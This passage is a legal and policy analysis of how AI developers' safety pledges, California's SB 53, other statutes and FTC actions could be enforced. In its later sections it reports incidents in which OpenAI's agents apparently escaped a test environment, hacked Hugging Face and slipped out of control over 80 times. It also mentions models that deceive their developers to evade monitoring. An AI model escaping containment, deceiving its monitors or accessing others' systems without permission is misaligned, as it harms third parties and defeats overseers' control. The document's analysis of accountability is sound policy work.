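*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can choose whether to sign a safety pledge, and those who sign and then cheat face a sanction. Two developers compete for a large prize, V, over an average of W rounds. Working safely costs money and moves a developer forward at speed 1. Cutting corners costs nothing and moves it forward at a speed s, greater than 1, but with probability r a disaster wipes out its winnings.

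Suppose the prize, V, is much bigger than everything else at stake, and a safe developer needs W rounds to finish. Two safe developers then each earn about V/2W per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, but each loses everything with probability r, so each expects (1 − r)sV/2W per round. Both are therefore better off safe when r is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one can take the whole prize, so competition favours safety only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. When r is between the two thresholds, developers would do better if everyone were safe, but competition makes them unsafe.

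Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy the successful ones. Any two could agree to work safely. If one broke the agreement, either the other or an outside institution could slow it down, but a developer that punished another also lost some speed. In the lower part of the range of risk where competition causes harm, the most successful strategy was to sign agreements, work safely with anyone else who signed, punish those who broke the agreement, and skip precautions against anyone who refused to sign. At higher risks, developers tended to work safely without signing. At low risks, most refused to sign and accepted the risk, which in this model was best for the developers as a group.

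When all unsafe work was instead punished in the model, whether or not the developer had signed a pledge, severe punishment that was easy to impose deterred developers from taking worthwhile risks. Weak punishment left a lot of unsafe work in the middle range. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary pledges with sanctions do better than sanctions for everyone. Pledges also worked less well when punishment was weak, because some developers signed and then cheated.

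Anthropic's appendix on competitors is like the winning strategy without the punishment. In it, Anthropic promises to be careful when its rivals are careful, but leaves itself free to act otherwise when they aren't. Nobody can slow Anthropic down if it breaks that promise, and Anthropic can't slow down a rival that only pretends to be careful.

Voluntary pledges are likely to work much less well in the real world than in the model, where developers always notice a cheat (so p is effectively 1) and a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster hurt millions of other people, cutting corners would be bad for society at risks far below 33%, and the freedom to stay out of the pledge would be a serious loophole. Still, the model shows that developers can have good reason to join a pledge that punishes them for cheating, provided that it leaves them free to compete with those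 who stay out.

### Between a rigid promise and an empty one

A developer can safely bind itself alone to anything that barely slows it in the race. Williams and Freund suggest committing a minimum number of staff to its safety goals, or requiring a board vote before it deploys a model above a certain capability. It can also let inspectors in without waiting for its rivals, who can't respond to restraint that they can't see. Long delays would slow it more, so it makes sense to attach conditions to a promise to delay. How firmly the promise binds the developer then depends on who can change it or declare that the conditions have failed.

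Under Anthropic's current rules, its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. In May 2025, it narrowed the range of insiders that one of its security standards had to guard against, eight days before it first applied that standard to a new model. The company said the relevant threats did not call for such protection. This may well be right, but nobody outside had a chance to test the explanation beforehand.

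A notice period would have helped. The developer could publish any weaker rules 90 days in advance, keep the old ones in force until then, and exempt models already in training from the change. Stricter rules could take effect at once. New York and New Jersey did something similar with their bond covenant, which they at first lifted only for bonds they had not yet sold. A notice period doesn't stop a determined company from weakening its rules, but it gives employees, customers and legislators time to object before the change takes effect.

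Requiring outside consent is stronger. The developer would need the agreement of a body it doesn't control to weaken the promise, but not to strengthen it. The Port Authority bondholders' procedure may have been unwieldy, so to avoid the same problem this body should be small and have a deadline, perhaps 30 days. If it doesn't answer in time, a named substitute should decide.

The developer can also state its grounds for departure in advance. "If competition requires it" is almost useless as a ground, because that condition always seems to be met. A better ground would be a named evaluator's confirmation that a rival has released a model past the same threshold with weaker safeguards. The text should also limit the departure to what the new situation requires, in line with Justice Blackmun's question about whether a smaller change would have been enough.

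A sunset date can apply to a promise or to a departure from it. A developer that can't foresee the next five years could bind itself for 18 months and then renew, which is more honest than promising forever and revising whenever it likes. The promise might expire just when it is most needed, so the developer should have to announce well beforehand whether it will renew. A departure should expire much sooner. If a developer lowers its safeguards because of a rival, the old level should return after, say, 60 days unless the evaluator confirms that the reason still holds.

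A clause that combined these devices might read: "We will not use or release a model past this threshold until the evaluator confirms that our safeguards meet the standard. We may depart from this for 60 days at a time if the evaluator confirms that a rival has released such a model with weaker safeguards. We may weaken this clause only with the evaluator's consent and 90 days' notice, and never for a model already in training." Anthropic could have adopted a clause like this in 2026 without promising to pause while its rivals continued. But its board could still delete the clause along with the rest of the policy, unless someone outside the company had a legal right to prevent it.

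## Who can sue when a developer breaks a public promise?

Anthropic's promise to pause was public for more than two years. If the company had openly broken it by training a new model, an ordinary member of the public would probably still have had no contract claim.

American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if the promisor received something in exchange, called consideration. A published promise can meet this requirement. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, an English case of 1892, a company had advertised £100 for anyone who used its inhaler as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill won the money because she had done what the company asked of its readers, whereas a developer that publishes a safety framework doesn't ask its readers to do anything.

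A developer's customers have a contract with it, but that contract does not usually include the safety framework. In 2004 passengers sued Northwest Airlines for giving their records to NASA despite the privacy policy on its website. A federal judge dismissed the case, holding that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts. He also noted that the passengers did not claim to have read the policy.

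The developer's power to amend its policy may also make its promises unenforceable. A promise is illusory if it leaves the promisor free to do as it likes, as in "I will pay you if I feel like it", and courts do not treat such a promise as consideration. In 2009 a federal judge in Texas refused to let the video-rental chain Blockbuster hold a customer to an arbitration clause, because Blockbuster could change its terms whenever it wanted. But the Texas Supreme Court had upheld an arbitration programme at Halliburton in 2002. Halliburton had to give ten days' notice before ending the programme, and its amendments could not affect disputes it already knew about. A notice period for weakening a safety promise could therefore help make the promise enforceable.

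The person suing also needs standing, which is the right to have a court hear the claim. Federal courts require a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. If a developer skips a safety test and slightly raises the risk to everyone, no one can easily show such an injury. State courts can be more flexible, but contract law still reserves most claims for the parties to the contract.

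### How an outsider can get a claim

The main exception is for a third-party beneficiary, someone the parties to a contract intended both to benefit and to give rights under it. Benefiting from the contract is not enough to qualify. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), residents of East Los Angeles sued companies that had taken federal money to hire and train the area's unemployed, alleging that the companies had not provided the jobs. The California Supreme Court rejected their claim, partly because the contracts let the government recover its money and did not suggest that the companies would also have to compensate residents.

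A contract about AI safety should therefore name who may sue. It should also say that the parties cannot change it without that person's consent. Otherwise they can usually change it until that person has relied on it, sued on it or accepted it at their request.

Promissory estoppel can help people who relied on a promise but had no contract. They must show that the promisor should have expected them to rely on the promise, that they did rely on it, and that not enforcing it would be unjust. In 1982 two Minnesota newspapers promised a political consultant anonymity and then named him as their source, and he lost his job. The state's highest court found no contract but eventually upheld a $200,000 award under promissory estoppel.

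A researcher who turned down another job because a developer had promised her team computing power might have a similar claim, but she would have difficulty proving a definite promise. In 1980 steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, argued that U.S. Steel had promised to keep two mills open while they were profitable, and that they had worked harder as a result. They lost because the court accepted the company's way of measuring profit, under which the mills were losing money. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute would probably lead to a similar dispute over measurement. Even if the researcher won, the court might only compensate her for what she lost by taking the job, without ordering the developer to provide the computing power.

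A government body can be a stronger enforcer if the developer signs a contract with it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* draws on its author's experience at CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. CFIUS can require companies to sign agreements that it can verify, monitor and enforce. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaking one. Companies accept these terms because they need the committee to clear their deals. An agency that can't block a new model has less to bargain with, although it could make safety promises a condition of buying the developer's products.

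### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, does not need a contract to act against a deceptive practice. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta, a former AI policy lead at Google, calls such action the main way to enforce a company's public commitments.

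The FTC often uses this power in privacy cases. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates (November 9)* (2026), the FTC is suing the telehealth company Hims and Hers for allegedly sharing health information with Meta, Snap and others after assuring customers of their privacy. That assurance obviously mattered to those customers. It would be harder to show that someone bought a chatbot subscription because of the developer's threshold for biological weapons.

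A broken promise is also not necessarily a false statement, because the developer may have intended to keep it. The FTC has a better case if the developer keeps advertising a safeguard after abandoning it. A developer that openly withdraws its promise is therefore safer from a deception claim than one that quietly ignores it.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, whatever the company has said. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A broken promise can meet this test. Orkin, a pest-control company, sold "lifetime" guarantees with a fixed annual fee and then raised the fee for about 207,000 customers. The FTC ruled that this was unfair, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1988.

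The FTC applied the same idea to a promise made to an industry in its 2008 case against Negotiated Data Solutions (N-Data). To persuade the engineers' association IEEE to include its technology in a standard for computer networks, National Semiconductor promised in 1994 to license the relevant patents to anyone for a single payment of $1,000. IEEE adopted the technology, and manufacturers built it into their equipment. National later sold the patents to Vertical Networks, which knew about the promise but demanded much more money. N-Data then acquired the patents, also knowing about the promise, and continued to seek higher royalties.

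By then manufacturers could not easily switch to another technology, so the patent owner could charge far more than in 1994. The FTC voted three to two to treat the breach as unfair. N-Data settled and agreed to offer the original $1,000 licence to anyone before enforcing the patents against them. The settlement therefore held N-Data to a promise that an earlier owner had made.

The N-Data settlement is a useful precedent for cases where a developer changes hands or business customers have built products around a promised safeguard. It is not a very secure precedent, because no court ruled on the FTC's theory. The FTC's chairman, Deborah Majoras, dissented, objecting to the use of consumer-protection powers on behalf of large computer companies. A safety promise to the general public is also different, since the public may not have bought or built anything in reliance on it.

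The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act of this kind. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid nothing, but it agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. L, the size of the penalty in the reneging inequality, may therefore be small for the first breach and very large for the second, which offers little protection if the first breach is the dangerous one.

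Private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act. State attorneys general can sue under similar state laws, many of which also let consumers sue. Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in October 2026, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC opened its own investigation of AI developers in the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) had earlier reported that the inquiry also covered METR, a testing non-profit.

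The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Investigators want to know whether the companies took reasonable precautions against their models' unpredictable behaviour and whether they made misleading claims about safety. They also intend to question senior executives under oath.

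These demands could help reveal a breach, though they are not accusations. The FTC can compel a developer to produce test results and internal messages that no customer would see. But the investigation seems to be mainly about incidents and product claims, so it is weak evidence that the FTC would sue a developer for breaking its safety framework.

The FTC also has some ties to the government's wider AI policy. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, but the president also created it to keep America ahead in AI. Ferguson has said the FTC will enforce existing law strictly. He has also warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep out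 competitors.

### Investors

Investors can sue when a false statement about safety costs them money. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that they relied on it and lost money because of it. Courts often presume reliance for widely traded shares.

Aspirational statements usually fail this test. Hewlett-Packard had promoted its code of ethics before its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 for violating it. Investors sued when the shares fell. A federal appeals court dismissed their case in 2017, finding that the code was "inherently aspirational" and did not promise that everyone would follow it.

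Specific claims about past or present conduct expose a company to more legal risk. After an explosion killed 29 workers at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors alleged that Massey had misled them about its safety record, including its published injury rates. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. Similarly, an AI developer's false statement that "we tested this model for thirty days before release" could support a claim, though "safety is our priority" is unlikely to.

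The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving that it lied deliberately. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbot. Such warnings help protect a company, but less so if they describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

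Investors are an awkward substitute for the public in these lawsuits. If a developer skips a promised safety test and its shares rise, investors have no loss to sue over. If the shares later collapse and investors sue and win, the company pays them, and people harmed by the model get none of that money.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and nobody has the job of checking compliance.

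The four undertakings would give different people a possible claim.

| Undertaking | Who might sue | On what ground | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have strong internal controls to monitor models and stop them from hacking | The owner of a system that a model hacked | Computer-misuse or negligence law | Damages |
| Empower an internal team to check the controls and see that problems are fixed | The FTC or a state attorney general | Deception, if the company falsely claims to have such a team | An order, and possibly penalties under state law |
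| Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | Investors or the FTC | A false claim that an independent audit took place | Damages if investors lost money, or an FTC order |
| Have an independent board committee oversee the work and see that problems are fixed | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | The directors' duty to oversee serious risks | Money paid to the company, or changes to its governance |

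A victim of hacking can sue without invoking the accord. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The suit relies on a California law against computer misuse. In a later case, the accord might help as evidence of the precautions developers themselves considered reasonable.

Shareholders also have a claim that doesn't depend on the accord. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. A developer's board that ignored a known danger could face a similar suit. But directors are liable only if they fail at oversight in bad faith, so having a committee that met would probably protect them, even if it made poor decisions.

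No one listed in the table could easily make a company carry out the promised audit. The signatories wrote "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, and Homeland Security Newswire points out that government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement. The FTC would probably start with a later, firmer sentence, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the government promised nothing in return, so the accord would not have been a contract with the government even if the companies had written "will".

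It would also be hard to decide whether a company had complied. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord does not define an independent auditor, set a testing method or require anyone to publish the results. It only calls for companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator, which could mean an occasional visit, though Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, understands them to have agreed to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle.

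### Making the audit enforceable

The auditing undertaking could instead read as follows:

"Before releasing any model trained with more computing power than the schedule states, the company will give the named auditor full access to it for 30 days. The auditor will report to the board and the Commerce Department on whether the listed controls worked. The company will not release the model until it has published the auditor's conclusions. It makes this promise in exchange for the same promise from the other signatories. The named non-profit is an intended beneficiary and may seek a court order enforcing this clause, and it need not prove financial loss. Nobody may amend or end the clause without the non-profit's written consent."

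The signatories' promises to each other supply the consideration that the accord lacks. Naming a beneficiary avoids the problem in *Martinez*, and limiting amendments stops the signatories from cancelling the promise together. Anyone can also check whether a company published the conclusions before releasing the model.

Some legal risks would remain. A federal court might still ask how the non-profit itself had been injured, so the contract should name a suitable state court. A judge could also refuse to block a release even though the contract provides for such an order. And an agreement between rivals about when to release products could attract antitrust complaints. A separate contract between each developer and the government would reduce the antitrust risk.

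A more modest option is to require a statement of fact about the developer's safety controls. Companies that apply the UK's corporate governance code must now declare each year whether their material controls were effective and describe any that were not, according to Mondaq's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements*. If an AI developer's board made a similar declaration about its safety controls, the FTC or investors would have a specific claim to test. But UK auditors only have to check the declaration for inconsistencies with what they already know. UK boards also choose which controls count as material, so an AI developer should have to list its controls in advance.

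### The case for a voluntary accord

There is a reasonable case for starting with a voluntary agreement. Nobody yet knows which audits of frontier models work best, and a contract could lock in a bad method. The National Law Review suggests that a general duty to have effective, independently tested controls may last longer than detailed technical rules. Six competitors also accepted the same basic structure at once, and they might not have if each clause had exposed them to lawsuits. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the agreement "in many ways a positive step".

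Mehta adds that companies have a commercial reason to comply, because customers want products they can trust. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that existing security laws would punish negligent companies anyway, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

Uncertainty about methods is a good reason to leave the technical details open, but it doesn't explain why the companies could not promise to name an auditor by a certain date and publish its conclusions. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 White House promises, told Sanger that the government knew even then that voluntary pledges would not be enough.

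### Why liability can reward silence

Suppose one developer promises 30 days of outside testing and allows only 25, while another promises nothing and allows none. The first developer is more careful, but it is the only one that has broken a promise. If courts punish that breach severely, the first developer's lawyers will tell it to promise less next time.

Lawyers already give similar advice about climate goals. Mondaq's *2026 Annual Report And Proxy Season* suggests describing them as aspirations rather than commitments, unless the company is working towards them within a set period. This is sensible advice for a client, and the same caution may explain why the White House accord uses "believe" and "should" so often.

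Liability also discourages promises that a company never intended to keep, which makes the remaining promises more informative. A contract can protect honest developers by giving them a short time to correct minor lapses, such as tests that finish three days late. Large customers can refuse to buy from a developer that promises nothing. Negligence law and the FTC's rule against unfair practices already apply to companies that make no promises, and a statute can impose the same safety duty on every developer.

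## What changes when a law turns a company's safety policy into a duty?

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires each large developer to follow a safety framework that the developer writes itself, and doesn't set a level of safety that every model must reach.

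### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. It is mostly about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition only counts harm that the model helps cause by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

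A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the steps it took to fulfil the framework.

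Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The developer must send the office a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

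Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside evaluator will test every model for two weeks before release, and the developer releases one after only a week of testing. Before 2026 the public would probably have had no claim. Under SB 53 the attorney general can seek a penalty without showing that anyone relied on the promise or was harmed by the breach, so the argument that defeated John Perry's gold-clause claim, that he had suffered no loss, would not help the developer.

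SB 53 also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. This exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its framework can still break the duty to comply with it.

### What the developer can still change

SB 53 lets the developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. The law requires it to describe how it approaches each of the ten subjects, but sets no minimum for most of them. A framework that promises to "consider" outside testing where appropriate would be very hard to violate.

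The developer can also weaken its framework without anyone's permission. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, and SB 53 doesn't require the justification to be good. For example, the developer could delete its promise to run the two-week test on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March, explaining that competition had made the test impractical. The attorney general might argue that the old text, still on the website, had misled people, and the release-day summary might also reveal the change. But the law doesn't clearly forbid this sequence, which a notice period for weaker rules would have prevented.

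Under SB 53, a developer can't excuse a violation of its safety policy by amending the policy afterward. If it skips a test that the policy promises, deleting the promise the next day does not undo the violation. This improves on a voluntary policy because the developer has to adopt a weaker rule before acting on it, and give a public reason that legislators and its own employees can compare with what it said earlier.

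The duty is also limited to the framework the developer adopts under the law. SB 53 gives much less protection to a promise that appears only in a separate policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The definition of a critical safety incident leaves another gap. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, or to harm on a catastrophic scale. It must report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A serious hack that injures nobody could therefore go unreported, depending on how the developer reads these conditions. The public can't request the reports that developers do file, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised yearly totals and summaries.

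### Employees who report a breach

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company skipped a test. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, give each person who reports monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

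An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without the attorney general's help. If she was dismissed, for example, she first has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can ask for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees into silence when deciding whether to grant the order, which stays in force if the company appeals. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

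The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a missing test may not qualify. But California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report lawbreaking to the authorities, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. Before 2026, an engineer who reported that her company had broken its safety framework was often reporting only a broken promise. Breaking the framework is now illegal, so the general law can protect her. Neither law gives her a clear right to go to the press.

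These protections mainly raise p, the chance that someone outside the company sees a breach. The size of the increase depends on whether employees trust the protections. A researcher who wants to work at another AI company may keep quiet even if she would win in court.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline than SB 53's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and created an office in its financial regulator to supervise developers.

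Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act's Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted, explains one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements another way.

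| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The EU sets the duty, and the developer writes a framework to meet it |
| Who checks? | The attorney general, with reports to the Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general and a new state office | An independent auditor, every year | The European Commission's AI Office, and outside evaluators in many cases |
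| When does it start? | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Can the company lower its own bar? | Yes, if it publishes the change and a reason | Yes, on similar terms | Probably, though the auditor should notice | Only if it still meets the Act's duty to reduce risk |

The last row matters most for a developer under pressure. In Europe, a company can follow its own framework and still break the law because the framework is too weak. The Commission can demand information, test the model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. The meaning of "systemic risk" is very open to dispute. The Code still lets developers propose their own limits on acceptable risk, but someone else can reject those limits.

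Illinois's audit would help catch breaches that no employee reports, because an auditor who sees the test records can notice them without waiting for an accident. But an audit against a weak framework would only confirm that the company had kept its weak promises.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and as a precaution treated it as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first model it had put at that level. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had examined the Seoul promises, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

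OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with the ability to work on its own over long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and planned to clarify it. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked this ability.

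If the policy were voluntary, OpenAI could have ended the matter by clarifying the wording. Under SB 53, the old wording still matters because compliance depends on what the framework required on the day of release. A court would have to decide how to read an ambiguous rule that OpenAI wrote for itself. The legislature directed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally in favour of its purposes, which may help the state. But judges are often reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule, and OpenAI's reading isn't absurd.

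The Midas Project could publicise its complaint but could not sue for the penalty. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over it, so the allegation remains untested. If the state pursues only the clearest breaches, developers gain from writing ambiguous frameworks.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It relies on two older bodies of law, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, and its cover does not cite SB 53.

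The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but in fact "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. It also claims that OpenAI let agents access other organisations' systems without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

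A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community or many people. Here the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. California has used this theory against companies before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld much of an order that three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

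OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer had found, AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the* (2026) reports. He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

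No court has ruled on any of the claims, and they don't all rest on the same kind of evidence.

| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face | OpenAI acknowledges it |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state reports that OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks |
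| OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards | Alleged |
| The Hugging Face attack was foreseeable | Alleged |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Alleged. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |
| OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance | A legal question for the court |

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". That is not an admission that it broke the law, because a company can learn from an accident that it could not reasonably have foreseen. It therefore matters a great deal whether, as the state claims, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were already outside the test environment and misusing other people's resources.

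The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 provides a money penalty for breaking a framework but doesn't mention injunctions (court orders to stop). The Unfair Competition Law allows injunctions, and violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under it, so the state could try to get an injunction based on a breach of SB 53. Under the older laws, the state can also bring claims over internal policies and public assurances that OpenAI never put in its framework.

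Private groups may be able to take a similar route. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property, which many critics of AI developers cannot do. A group that can show such a loss could cite *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), in which the California Supreme Court let customers base an unfair-competition claim on a federal banking law that gave them no right to sue directly. The group could argue that the same reasoning applies to SB 53. A developer would probably reply that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general, and a court could agree.

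### Are the penalties large enough?

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That is about $5.4 billion a month, or $7.4 million an hour.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of one month's revenue | Time needed to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.02% | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.02% to 0.06% | 8 to 24 minutes |
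| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | Less than 0.0001% | About a second |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 36%, if the previous year's revenue was also $65 billion | 11 days |

In the reneging inequality, a developer breaks its promise when the gain, G, is greater than p × q × L + R. Suppose skipping a promised delay brings in 1% of a month's revenue, or $54 million. Even if the state is certain to discover and punish the breach, a single penalty under SB 53 adds only $1 million to the cost of reneging. The loss of future trust, R, would have to cost the company at least $53 million to deter it.

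The European maximum fine of $1.95 billion is a much stronger deterrent. It would deter the same breach if the chance of being detected and punished (p × q) were above 2.8%, even if the company lost no trust. But if the company gained a month's revenue from the breach, the maximum fine would be too small even if punishment were certain. The maximum also depends on the previous year's revenue, which may be much lower for a fast-growing company. If the previous year's revenue had been $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, less than two days of current revenue.

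How a court counts violations can change these results a lot. If each of the 80 reported losses of control counted once, the penalties under the Unfair Competition Law would be $200,000 per defendant. If every misled customer counted, the penalties could reach billions. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation under this law and a related one. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations either. Fifty separate breaches could cost $50 million, still less than 1% of a month's revenue.

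These percentages compare fines with revenue, but a company pays fines out of what remains after its costs. A developer that is losing money may care more about $50 million than the percentages suggest. Even so, SB 53's penalty alone is too small to deter a leading developer that expects a substantial gain from a violation.

### What injunctions and publicity add

An order to give up profits reduces the gain itself. If the court takes back the whole gain whenever it punishes a breach, reneging pays only when

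G × (1 − p × q) > p × q × L + R.

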